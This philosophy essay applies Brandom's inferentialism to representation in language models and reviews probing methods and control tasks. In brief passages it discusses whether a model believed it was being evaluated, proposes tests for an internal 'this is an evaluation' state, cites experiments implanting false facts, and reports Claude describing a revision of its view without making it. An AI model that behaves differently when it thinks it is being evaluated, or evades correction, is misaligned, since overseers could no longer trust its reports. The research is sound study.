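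A purely causal theory has particular trouble with the second condition. The pellet makes the frog snap, but it doesn't give the frog a reason to snap or a reason to think that snapping was a mistake. Brandom wants the mushroom itself to count for or against the judgement that it is a death cap, which requires that the person judging can treat the mushroom as a reason.

### A stick in a pond

Brandom uses the example of a stick half under water to explain how anyone could do this. A woman looks at the stick and comes to believe that it is bent. She pulls it out and sees that it is straight. She has believed all along that it is rigid and that taking it out of the water would not change its shape. She can't keep all these beliefs, because they are jointly incompatible.

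At first she knows only that there is a mistake somewhere. But in treating the two beliefs about shape as incompatible, she already takes them to be about the same stick, since there would be no conflict if one stick were bent and another straight. Brandom calls this triangulation, and it requires no separate judgement that the two beliefs are about the same thing.

To resolve the conflict, she keeps the belief that the stick is straight and gives up the belief that it is bent, perhaps because she trusts her eyes less when she looks through both air and water. She now treats the straightness as real and the bend as only an appearance. Because both beliefs are about the same stick, the bend was an appearance *of* the straight stick. She judges her earlier belief wrong by the standard of the stick as she now takes it to be.

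This meets the first condition because it describes what a person must do to treat her beliefs as representations. It also meets the second, because her reason for rejecting the other belief is the straightness of the stick, together with what she believes about refraction or the reliability of her eyesight.

She compared one belief with another, never with the stick itself, and she might have kept the wrong one. Brandom does not deny this, and Hegel himself says that "consciousness provides itself with its own standard". The example explains what it is to *treat* something as reality, which a person can do while being wrong about it.

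Her latest belief does not become the standard, because she would give it up on the same terms as the earlier one. If she laid the stick against a ruler and found a slight curve, she would conclude that it had been curved even when it looked straight, not that it had become curved when she changed her mind. Her willingness to revise either belief shows that she judges both by the stick's actual shape.

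### How a fact can count against a belief

Brandom holds that a fact can serve as a reason only if it has the same kind of structure as a belief. Like beliefs, facts exclude one another and follow from one another. For example, pure copper can't stay solid above 1085 degrees Celsius, and a straight stick can't also be bent. If nothing excluded anything else, the world wouldn't be any definite way.

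The exclusions take different forms in the world and in belief. The stick cannot be both straight and bent, whereas the woman can believe that it is both, at least for a moment, but ought not to. Brandom regards the impossibility and the prohibition as two forms of a single content, so when she obeys the prohibition, she treats her beliefs as answerable to a world in which certain things are impossible.

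Brandom does not think the world is made of thoughts, though he may sound as if he does. He distinguishes what we need in order to understand a property from what must exist for something to have it. Suppose we call a planet "supraterran" if it has more than twice the mass of the Earth. Nobody could understand this word without the concept of the Earth, but there could be supraterran planets even if the Earth had never formed. Similarly, Brandom thinks nobody could understand impossibility without knowing how to give up incompatible claims, but copper would melt at the same temperature even if nobody existed to make claims.

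This answers the charge of idealism, though the step from facts to reasons remains debatable. If the woman is right, her reason for giving up the first belief is the fact that the stick is straight. If she is wrong, there is no such fact, and she had only a belief. A critic can say that her reasoning looked the same in both cases, so her reason was the belief in both. Brandom can reply that she offered the shape of the stick as her reason, not her opinion of it, which is why the reason fails if the stick turns out to be curved.

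### Caused by a fact, assessable by it, answerable to it

Three relations between a state and a fact are easy to confuse. The fact can cause the state, other people can use the fact to assess the state, and the system that has the state can treat the fact as the standard for assessing it.

A fall causes a bruise, but it makes no sense to ask whether the bruise is correct. Conversely, tomorrow's rain can't have caused today's weather forecast, although it will determine whether the forecast was right. So a fact can be the standard for a claim without being one of its causes.

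The first two relations hold in the thermostat without the third. If a lamp warms the strip and keeps the switch open in a freezing room, the owner can say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong, and she is right by the standard she and the manufacturer apply. If she moves the lamp, the strip cools and the switch closes. The thermostat has changed state, just as it would have if the room had really been warm at first, but it has not corrected a mistake.

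A person fooled by the same lamp would behave differently. When she noticed the mistake, she would conclude that the room had been cold all along. She might take back what she had told someone ten minutes earlier, put on the coat she had decided she didn't need, and stop trusting thermometers near lamps. To treat the temperature as her standard, she has to update her state and also reconsider what she had concluded from the old one.

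It isn't clear how much of this a system needs. A dog that sees its owner put a treat under one cup, finds nothing there and searches under the others has in some way dropped an expectation, though it can't give a reason. If meeting the critical responsibility in practice were enough, the dog might have the beginnings of a judgement. On Brandom's account, the dog has practical intentionality but does not judge, because judging requires all three responsibilities together. Someone who thinks the dog is closer to the woman than to the thermostat can still use Brandom's distinctions, but will want to know what each responsibility adds.

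### Neither a rule in the head nor a mere habit

The woman at the pond doesn't have to think "whether my belief is correct depends on the stick". If she did, that thought would be another judgement, and she would need a further one to relate it to its own object, and so on. Brandom avoids this regress by saying that she distinguishes appearance from reality through what she does. In his terms, the shape of the stick is something *for* her, because she can state it, while the difference between how the stick looked and how it is may only be something *to* her, because she shows it by giving up one of her beliefs.

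In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom draws on Kant and Wittgenstein to argue more generally that acting correctly cannot always mean following a rule that one could state. The child with the lollipops might follow the rule "Put the purple ones in this pile." To apply it correctly, she needs to know which lollipops count as purple. If this takes a second rule, perhaps "Purple is the colour between red and blue", she can misapply that one too. Any rule she adds must also be applied correctly, so at some point she must be able to do the right thing without consulting a rule.

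Brandom also denies that the standard is simply what people regularly do. Suppose the child has put 49 purple lollipops and one blue one into the pile. Her behaviour departs from the pattern *purple* but fits the pattern *purple, or that blue one*. Any finite series of actions fits countless patterns, so if fitting one of them were enough to be correct, nobody could ever make a mistake. Brandom compares this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to get a desired result. It is the same as the disjunction problem, but with patterns of behaviour instead of causes.

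Adding that adults correct the child doesn't help, because their corrections also form a finite series and an adult can correct her wrongly. In one of Brandom's examples, a community allows people to enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain kind of tree. It might beat anyone who enters without a leaf, or bar him from the weekly festival. A beating can be described without mentioning any norm, but being barred means that he is no longer *entitled* to go, and going anyway would break a further norm.

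Brandom thinks that the norms of reasoning work like those in the festival example. If a person can't defend a claim, she loses her entitlement to it, and others should no longer rely on it as a premise. Whether they are right to withhold that entitlement is also a normative question. His account therefore explains norms by other norms and never reduces them to physical facts. Millikan, by contrast, tries to derive her norms from the history of selection. Brandom's account won't satisfy readers who want to explain representation without assuming any norms, but his two arguments show why neither stated rules nor regular behaviour would give them such an explanation.

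### What someone else's belief is about

In the pond example, one person holds both conflicting beliefs. Elsewhere, Brandom explains aboutness through two people who disagree. Suppose a hunter believes there is a deer in front of her, and a companion who can see better remarks that she believes of a cow that it is a deer. The hunter would not describe her belief that way. The companion uses *deer* to report a commitment of hers and *cow* to take on a commitment of his own.

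The same division appears whenever someone says what another person's belief is *of* or *about*. Henry Adams, an American historian, held that Benjamin Franklin had only popularised the lightning rod. If Adams thought of Franklin as the inventor of bifocals, he believed *that* the inventor of bifocals did not invent the lightning rod. A speaker who thinks Franklin invented both can say that Adams believed *of* the inventor of the lightning rod that he did not invent it. Adams would have objected to this description, but the speaker isn't accusing him of a contradiction.

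Brandom's general rule is that if $B$ claims that $t$ is $F$, and $A$ accepts that $t = t'$, then $A$ may say that $B$ claims of $t'$ that it is $F$, whether or not $B$ accepts the identity. In the example, $t$ is the inventor of bifocals and $t'$ is the inventor of the lightning rod.

This lets people use each other's claims even when their beliefs differ greatly. A Zoroastrian and an astronomer may connect the word "sun" with very different inferences, so if meaning is inferential role, they do not quite mean the same thing by it. But if the Zoroastrian says the sun has risen, the astronomer can take this as information about the same star.

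On Egan's view, a scientist's purposes determine how to describe the content of a state. Brandom also gives the interpreter a role, but his interpreter can be wrong. If the animal in front of the hunter was a horse, her companion was wrong to say that her belief was about a cow. Whether either of them is right depends on what the animal is, and someone who comes closer with a torch can correct them both.

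### The barn façades

Reliability depends on what someone wants to infer. Brandom argues for this with an example that the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced in 1976. A man with good eyesight looks at a red barn in daylight and correctly believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that it is the only real barn in a county with 999 imitations, which are just painted fronts. He would have believed the same thing in front of any of the imitations, so Goldman concluded that he does not know that it is a barn.

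On this view, he lacks knowledge because he can't reliably recognise barns in that county. But Brandom asks us to suppose that the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, that façades are common in the rest of the country, and that most apparent barns in the world are real. The table gives invented numbers that fit this description. Each percentage is the share of apparent barns that are real, which is also the man's chance of being right if he calls one of them a barn.

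| Where the apparent barns are | Real barns | Apparent barns | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spot where he is standing | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The county | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The state | 99,001 | 100,000 | 99% |
| The country | 108,801 | 9,900,000 | 1.1% |
| The world | 100,108,801 | 109,900,000 | 91% |

All five figures are objective, and the man, his eyes and the barn are the same in every row. Only the *reference class* changes, which is the set of cases over which one counts successes. Brandom concludes that nothing in the world determines which of these classes is the right one, so there is no further fact about whether the man is reliable.

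For Brandom, to take someone as reliable is to endorse an inference from "he believes that there is a barn" to "there is a barn". The inference is good if the assessor adds the premise that the believer is in the state, but bad if she adds that he is in this county. Both premises are true, and the two verdicts don't contradict each other because they are about different inferences, so Brandom doesn't conclude that reliability is an illusion.

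Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that Brandom's argument does not undermine every account based on objective probabilities. He defends one on which a belief must track the truth, and he defines tracking by conditional probabilities. In a simple version, one would ask how probable it is that the man believes there is a barn if there is one, and how probable it is if there isn't:

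$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{barn}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{belief} \mid \text{no barn})$$

If the only alternatives to barns are façades, both probabilities are 1 everywhere, since the man always believes that he sees a barn. The result is that he can't tell barns from façades, whatever the proportion of real barns, which is an advantage over counting successes. But the second probability still depends on which cases without a barn one includes. If the county also contains 9,001 trees and houses that he would never mistake for a barn, that probability falls from 1 to about 0.1, because only 999 of the 10,000 cases would fool him. This kind of account therefore still needs a way to choose the alternatives.

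Any accuracy figure depends on a reference class in the same way. The unit that tracks common assertion predicts truth with 90 percent accuracy on all 100 statements, 100 percent on the 90 where truth and common assertion agree, and 0 percent on the other ten. Each figure is correct for its set of statements, and none of them is the unit's single true accuracy.

Someone who uses the unit to judge a new statement makes an inference like the assessor's. If she knows only that the statement resembles the 100, a high value is good evidence that it is true. If she then learns that the statement is a popular myth, the inference no longer holds, even though everything she knew before is still correct. Researchers who publish an accuracy figure should therefore report how they chose the test cases, and anyone who applies the figure to a new case needs a reason to think that it belongs in the same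 class as the test cases.

The narrowest class isn't always best. A class containing only the new case gives an accuracy of either 0 or 100 percent, but nobody can know which without knowing whether the statement is true. Someone relying on the accuracy figure will want the narrowest class for which she has enough examples, and she may have to change the class when she learns more about the case.

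## Whether Brandom's standard can apply inside a network

Brandom developed his account of representation for people, who can make claims, defend them and take them back. An activation at layer 12 of a language model does none of these things, so applying his standard to a network requires saying what it would mean for an internal state to meet it. It also requires deciding whether the standard is reasonable, since it seems to exclude many creatures that have minds.

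### Animals and infants

A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" seems to have the cookie in mind. Leighton uses this example in *Do LLMs Speak?* to argue against theories that all meaning requires complicated intentions. The child is just as much a problem for Brandom's standard, because she can't say what follows from her remark or give a reason for it.

In a July 2018 interview, published in Frápolli and Wischin's *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle* (2019), Brandom accepts the consequence and calls the line between creatures that use concepts and those that don't a sharp one. He thinks the psychologist Michael Tomasello has shown that some primates take part in norm-governed activity. But a creature that makes claims must also distinguish being *committed* to a claim from being *entitled* to it. Someone who says the train leaves at nine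 is committed to this even if she guessed, but she is entitled to it only if she has a reason, such as having read the timetable. Both statuses must carry over to whatever follows from the claim, and her friends must be able to rely on her word. Brandom sees no evidence that chimpanzees keep track of any of this.

Brandom is equally strict about simple uses of words. In his view, a speaker can't order someone to shut the door unless she could also say that the door is shut. The child's "want" would then be a sound that adults respond to appropriately, but not yet a request.

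This seems harsh, since children don't acquire the whole practice overnight. Brandom admits a tension between his pragmatism, which favours intermediate cases, and his rationalism, which favours sharp lines. One could soften his position by saying that the line marks the complete practice, which a child acquires in parts. A better reply is that the standard applies only to propositional content. Brandom allows that animals are directed at things in the practical sense, so a state that fails his standard might still represent something in the way that Harding or Millikan describes. We can therefore claim that OthelloGPT represents a board without applying Brandom's standard, though we come much closer to needing it if we claim that Claude Opus 4.6 *believed* it was being evaluated.

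### A cheaper source of norms

If a norm is needed only so that a state can be wrong, a network's training history may provide one, and this standard would be much less demanding than Brandom's. Millière and Buckner hold that researchers need a theory of function, or something like it, to distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain. They don't require the network to be able to give reasons.

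A Brandomian can answer that a state's function only allows somebody else to mark the state as wrong and gives the network no reason to change anything. This is true, but whether it matters depends on the purpose of the representation claim. An auditor who asks whether a model has mistaken a test for ordinary use needs a standard of correctness, and the state's function may be enough to provide one. She needs more if she wants to treat the state as a judgement, because she will expect it to support some of the model's other conclusions and rule out others. Two states could have the same function in training and differ greatly in which conclusions they support or rule out.

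### A part of a speaker

Another objection is that an activation is the wrong thing to apply Brandom's standard to. Brandom wrote in *Making It Explicit* that no pattern of moves by a single individual could make that individual's states inferentially articulated (quoted in Muhammad 2026, *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*). If one person alone is not enough, one activation certainly isn't. Looking for a commitment in an activation might be like chemically analyzing the ink in a ledger to find a debt, when it is the company that owes the money.

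But the entry does record a debt, and an outsider could work out which debt from how the bookkeepers use the entry. A Brandomian could similarly allow that an internal state has content indirectly. Suppose some state of a woman's brain disposes her to say that a mushroom is a death cap, to infer that it is poisonous, and to withdraw the claim when she sees that its gills are brown. It is reasonable to describe that state by the claim it enables her to make, even though the state itself doesn't claim anything.

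On this reply, a state in a language model has propositional content only if the model can make claims, just as the entry records a debt only because companies can owe money. The reply also requires deciding what counts as "the model", since one set of weights may run in thousands of conversations at once and produce conflicting statements in them. Muhammad treats a single conversation as the speaker, because companies present chatbots as unified partners in conversation.

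### Brandom on computers

Brandom sees no reason in principle why a computer could not make claims. He separates sapience from sentience, so he rejects the argument, which he attributes to the philosopher John Searle, that intelligence without experience makes no sense. In the interview he distinguishes a computer joining our practices and using words we have made meaningful from a group of computers giving meaning to their own messages without our help. He considers the second much more challenging. He says computers are already "second-class members" of our community because we use them as reporters to extend our senses.

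Brandom thinks the main obstacle is that ordinary reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that a new premise can turn a good inference into a bad one. If the kettle is on, the water will boil soon. If the kettle is on and there is a power cut, it won't. If the kettle is on, there is a power cut and the stove burns gas, it will. Nobody could check every possible complication before concluding anything, so a reasoner has to ignore them until one comes up. He connects this ability with the *frame problem*, the difficulty in computer science of getting a machine to update what matters and leave the rest alone.

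In *Between Saying and Doing*, Brandom had already used this kind of difficulty against what he calls pragmatic AI functionalism, the thesis that the ability to use language can be broken down into simpler, nonlinguistic abilities combined by an algorithm. *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language face the same difficulty. A deer that hears a twig snap has to revise some of its expectations about the clearing and keep the rest. If deer can do this, a functionalist may include it among the simpler abilities that make up language use. The reply doesn't explain how deer do it, but it does suggest that the problem isn't specific to language.

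Brandom gave the interview more than four years before ChatGPT was released. He thought it was unclear whether neural networks were suited to non-monotonic reasoning, and that what they turned out to do would settle the question.

### Whether inferentialism suits language models

Language models learn from text, which is full of inferences. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill (2022) that models learn what words mean by learning how concepts relate to one another. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machines exist, so its meaning must come from its connections with other concepts, and a model can learn these connections from text.

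*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) makes a similar case for Brandom's theory in particular. The usual account of meaning in language models is distributional: the contexts in which a word appears determine its meaning. Arai and Tsugawa think this explains too little. They also reject truth-conditional theories, on which a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it would be true, because such theories would make the models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Brandom's theory explains the content of thoughts through the content of language, so they believe one can apply it without first deciding whether a model has a mind.

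The argument against truth conditions is weak, since some philosophers accept the supposedly counterintuitive result. Leighton cites Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argued in 2025 that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Brandom's theory also leaves a hard question about the model, because it replaces the question of whether the model has a mind with that of whether it can undertake commitments.

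Arai and Tsugawa look for the normative side of language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model that learns to predict the raters' rankings, called the reward model, gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31.

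The ratings do set a standard of better and worse, but the loss formula contains only the difference between two scores. The loss is the same whether a rater marks an answer down for contradicting itself or for its tone. By contrast, a person who criticises a speaker's claim usually indicates what the speaker should take back. Training might still teach a model about contradictions if raters penalise them often enough, but the ratings alone don't hold it to anything it has said.

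Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, which fits poorly with Brandom's view. If raters all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a simple consensus theory counts the claim as true, whereas for Brandom its correctness depends on the Wall and the Moon, whatever the raters think. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between inferentialism and the way these networks process language, and they call for more empirical work.

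### Conforming to a norm and being bound by it

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, asks whether a language model can be a genuine language user without being responsible for what it produces, and argues that being able to follow inferential rules requires a certain kind of training. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, builds on this with Brandom's argument that regular behaviour is not enough for a norm. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a commitment she is answerable for. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts it to the statistics of text. Sambrotta concludes that the model conforms to the patterns of good inference without being bound by them, and that its outputs only simulate assertions.

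Part of this argument doesn't follow, because a network trained to optimise a statistical quantity may be sensitive to more than statistics. Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's training objective that it only predicts words. A child's learning can also be described physically, as changes to her synapses, without mentioning norms.

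The other part, whether a model can be bound by what it says, is harder to answer. According to Sambrotta, being bound is a status, so no amount of good performance can establish it. If a person makes a claim on Monday, others can hold her to it on Friday. A chatbot without memory starts the next conversation with no trace of the last one, and even if a user finds the old transcript, it is unclear what the model would lose by disowning what it said.

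In November 2025, Muhammad tried to find out what Claude Sonnet does under pressure. In a single conversation, he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered briefly, opposing a ban and favouring regulation. Muhammad read this as committing the model to four claims: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions bring real comfort to some people, they also carry risks such as dependency, and a ban would therefore be disproportionate.

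He then challenged the answer in two ways. One prompt introduced the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked whether they changed the model's view. Claude accepted that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely users, the appeal to free choice needs a further defence, which Claude didn't give.

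The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude agreed that this conflicted with what it had said about comfort, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it mostly spoke of what would follow *if* the data showed this, and never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view without quite revising its own.

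Muhammad draws only a narrow conclusion, since one conversation can't support much generalisation. Claude's response to the last prompt may also have been simple caution. It had only a user's word for the studies, and a careful person might have answered hypothetically too. Muhammad replies that the problem is how the caution works, because it lets the model describe a defeat without ever accepting the claim that would defeat it. Repeating the test with a model that could look up the studies would help distinguish caution from evasion.

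Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would do no better. He answers that a person's lapses occur within a practice in which others can later hold her to what she said, whereas readers supply most of the continuity in Claude's case. That answer would apply just as well if Claude had withdrawn its claim outright. The test can therefore show how well a model handles conflicts between claims, but his main reason for denying that the model takes part in the practice doesn't depend on the result.

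In Leighton's view, language models are *norm-sensitive*, because they adjust and repair what they say in ways that keep a conversation going. He doesn't consider them *norm-responsible*, because they don't treat what they say as commitments for which others can hold them to account. The distinction is useful for experiments because researchers can look for the effects of norm-sensitivity, including effects inside the network.

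### Consequence

In lectures at Lund University in 2025, Brandom treated reasons as relations of implication and incompatibility. Both relations suggest tests of an internal state, as does his requirement that people revise conflicting beliefs. Passing these tests would not be enough to meet his standard, but a network could still fail them.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network state has the content *this is a death cap*. If she sets that state during a run, the network should become more likely to infer that the mushroom is poisonous and should not go in the soup, but its answers about the weather should not change.

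An association between words could produce some of these effects. She can rule this out by using the fact that a claim's consequences depend on other premises. In an example of Brandom's that Muhammad recounts, "it's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry. So setting a state for *red* should have opposite effects in the two cases. In the invented figures below, one network has merely associated *red* with *ripe*, while the other combines the colour with the kind of berry.

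| Probability of "ripe" when the researcher sets the state to *red* | Raspberry | Blackberry |
|---|---|---|
| Network with an association | rises from 50% to 80% | rises from 50% to 80% |
| Network that combines the premises | rises from 20% to 90% | falls from 80% to 10% |

A researcher who tested only raspberries would see "ripe" rise in both networks and might credit both with the inference.

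Most experiments on consequences have changed a model's weights instead of a single activation. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits to facts, with questions about what else should change. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The editing methods of the time often failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best. The models could evidently draw many of the consequences when they received the fact as a premise, so weak reasoning can't explain all the failures. An edit could change the answer to one question without giving the model a new premise.

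Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) asked the model harder questions, including estimates several steps removed from the new fact, and also challenged it to defend the fact. Prompting and targeted weight edits both failed to implant facts deeply. Training on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model given a fact in a prompt can therefore draw the right consequences from it and still abandon it as soon as someone questions it, which is a good reason to test consequence and correction separately.

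Such experiments show that a change to the weights has spread, but not which state in the network carries it. To identify that state, a researcher has to change an activation. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its verbs no longer agreed reliably with their subjects. This is direct evidence about an internal state, but the choice of a verb is only one consequence, and a minor one compared with what follows from *this is a death cap*.

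### Incompatibility

A state with the content *the berry is red* should also count against whatever that content rules out. If a researcher induces that state, the network should become less likely to output that the berry is green all over, and any state for *green* in later layers should weaken.

This test is easy to pass by accident. A language model turns its scores for possible next words into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one word lowers all the others. Suppose "red", "green" and "round" are the only candidates after "The berry is" and have equal scores, which gives each a probability of 33 percent. If the researcher raises the score of "red" by 2, its probability rises to

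$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1 + 1} \approx 79\%,$$

and the other two fall to about 11 percent each. "Green" has dropped by exactly as much as "round", although a berry can easily be both red and round. She should therefore ask about each property in a separate yes-or-no question. If the state excludes what it ought to exclude, "Is it green?" should get a less confident yes than before, while the answer to "Is it round?" should stay the same.

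In Muhammad's conversation, Claude recognised that the stipulated studies conflicted with its remark about comfort, which is an example of incompatibility between whole claims. Recognising a conflict when asked about it is easier than being affected by it unprompted. A stricter version of his test would mention the studies in passing, ask about something else, and then check whether the model still used the claim about comfort as a premise. A researcher could also check whether a state for that claim inside the network had weakened before the model was asked about it.

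### Correction

The last test is whether the network revises the state when it receives conflicting evidence. A thermostat changes state in response to new input, but a person who finds that a belief is mistaken also reconsiders the conclusions she drew from it. The researcher should therefore introduce the conflicting evidence after the network has drawn conclusions from the state, and check whether it abandons those too.

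In the usual kind of language model, a state that was wrong never changes, because each position in the text receives information only from earlier positions. The activations computed for the first paragraph stay the same whatever the second paragraph says. The network can correct itself only by computing a new state at a later position and relying on that instead. Both states remain available to the layers that produce the next word, so finding the corrected one with a probe doesn't show that the network has stopped using the old one. A researcher can test this by intervening on each state in turn and seeing which one changes the answer.

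She also has to include evidence that should change nothing. Without it, a model that revises its view whenever a user objects would get every case right. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about 30 language models both for failing to revise and for revising without reason, using problems modelled on psychological experiments. For example, a model might be told that if Anna has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It is then told that she will study late only if the library stays open, which should make it less sure. The models generally struggled to revise such conclusions, and those that were better at revising often did worse when the new information gave them no reason to revise.

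This is the non-monotonic reasoning that Brandom regarded as the main obstacle. The results are from 2024 models, so they are poor evidence of what the strongest models can do now. The trade-off is still a reason to report both rates, because a single average could hide a model's tendency to give in to users.

The three tests could also be applied to a state that supposedly means *this is an evaluation*. If a researcher sets that state, the model should become more likely to conclude that the customers in its task are invented and that its emails will reach nobody, and less likely to say that it is in ordinary use. If it then receives good evidence that the customers are real, it should give up both conclusions and any plan based on them. The researcher can write down these predictions before running the experiment, and they are more specific than expecting the model to behave "differently".

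### What a state could pass without meeting the standard

A state that passed all three tests would have much of the inferential role that Brandom requires of a judgement. He would still deny that it was a judgement because, as with the child who sorts lollipops, getting many results right shows only a regularity and does not create an obligation.

The tests also leave out the distinction between commitment and entitlement. A researcher could extend them by telling the model that one of its earlier claims rested on a guess. A model that distinguishes the two should stop using the claim as a premise but still acknowledge having made it. Passing this test would show only that the model handles the distinction well, and Sambrotta and Muhammad could still say that nobody holds it to anything.

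No experiment on activations could settle this last point. Suppose two airlines run identical chatbots, and each chatbot tells a customer that she can have a refund. One airline has undertaken to honour whatever its chatbot says, and the other has told its customers not to rely on it. The activations in the two networks may be identical, but only the first airline's customer has been promised a refund, and the airline made that promise, using the chatbot to deliver it.

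## What probing experiments establish

Much of the published evidence for representation claims comes from probes that predict some property of new inputs with high accuracy, which is a simpler test than one of consequence or correction. Even on the permissive view, high accuracy is evidence of representation only if it comes from the activations, and sometimes it comes from the probe.

A probe can label parts of speech correctly even when the activations don't encode them. Suppose the activations contained only a distinct code for each word. With enough training data, a probe could learn from its labels that the code for "dog" goes with *noun* and the code for "eats" with *verb*, and it would then label those words correctly in new sentences. For this reason, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend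 on their skill as well as their materials.

Researchers developed the best-known controls for this problem in 2019 and 2020, mostly on networks that are now obsolete. The numbers they reported are now only of historical interest, but their reasoning applies to any network.

### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe could achieve by memorising, Hewitt and Liang gave it labels it could learn no other way. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations are lists of 1,024 numbers, and English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In their *control task*, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

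| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, passing through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the four probes are almost equally accurate. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also gets 92.8 percent of the meaningless tags right, so it could have got most of the real tags by memorising them, though this doesn't prove that it did. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain anything about grammar beyond the identity of each word. The linear probe memorises much less, so its success depends more on how ELMo arranges words in its activations.

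The two probes that pass the activation through ten numbers have the same number of weights, $10 \times 1{,}024 + 45 \times 10 = 10{,}690$, excluding constants. The nonlinear probe still does much better on the random tags, so a probe's capacity to memorise depends on its form as well as its size.

Even the ordinary linear probe predicts 71.2 percent of the random tags correctly, because the activation identifies the word and the word determines its tag. ELMo's activations therefore carry a lot of information about tags that have nothing to do with its training. On the permissive view, ELMo represents those tags too. Selectivity is better evidence about the format of information, because a simple probe can find the real tags more easily than the random ones. It can't show whether the information is present, since the activations contain information about both kinds of tag.

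Control tasks are good at detecting probes that memorise, but they can miss probes that compute the property themselves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that each word keeps the same tag throughout a control task, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb. The best model for such a task memorises the tags and guesses the most frequent one for unfamiliar words. A probe that computes a property by a rule might do badly on the control task and so look selective. In the earlier example of checking whether two numbers match, a probe with a few hidden units could learn to compare them but would be far too small to memorise thousands of random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though the probe, not the network, had made the comparison.

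The score can also make a good probe look bad. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe got 74.48 percent of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot encode the information in a task with random labels.

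### Untrained networks

Another control is to run the same probe on a network that has learned less. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context, into an untrained layer. A linear probe on that layer's output correctly predicted 96.3 percent of the real tags, compared with 97.2 percent on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6 percent on its second. The probe can do this well on an untrained layer because the layer combines each word with its neighbours without losing much information, so the probe can use both the word and its context.

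Hewitt and Liang conclude that a linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's second layer depends on properties that emerged in training, although accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. The probe predicts 75.7 percent of the random tags correctly from the untrained layer but only 65.2 percent from the second trained layer. This shows that word identity is harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe's part-of-speech accuracy there must depend more on something other than word identity.

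Comparing ELMo with a baseline that keeps its trained word vectors but randomises the layers above them measures only what training added to those layers. To measure what the whole network has learned, a researcher would have to randomise the word vectors as well. She should also keep the probe simple, because a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of her choice, as Sutter and colleagues showed in a 2025 result cited by Barez and colleagues.

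### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to achieve. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also measures this difficulty. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In one version, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed. She and Bob then each train the same probe on it and use the probe's predictions to compress the second block, train again on both blocks, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and $t_i$ labels sent by the end of block $i$, the total length over $S$ blocks is

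$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

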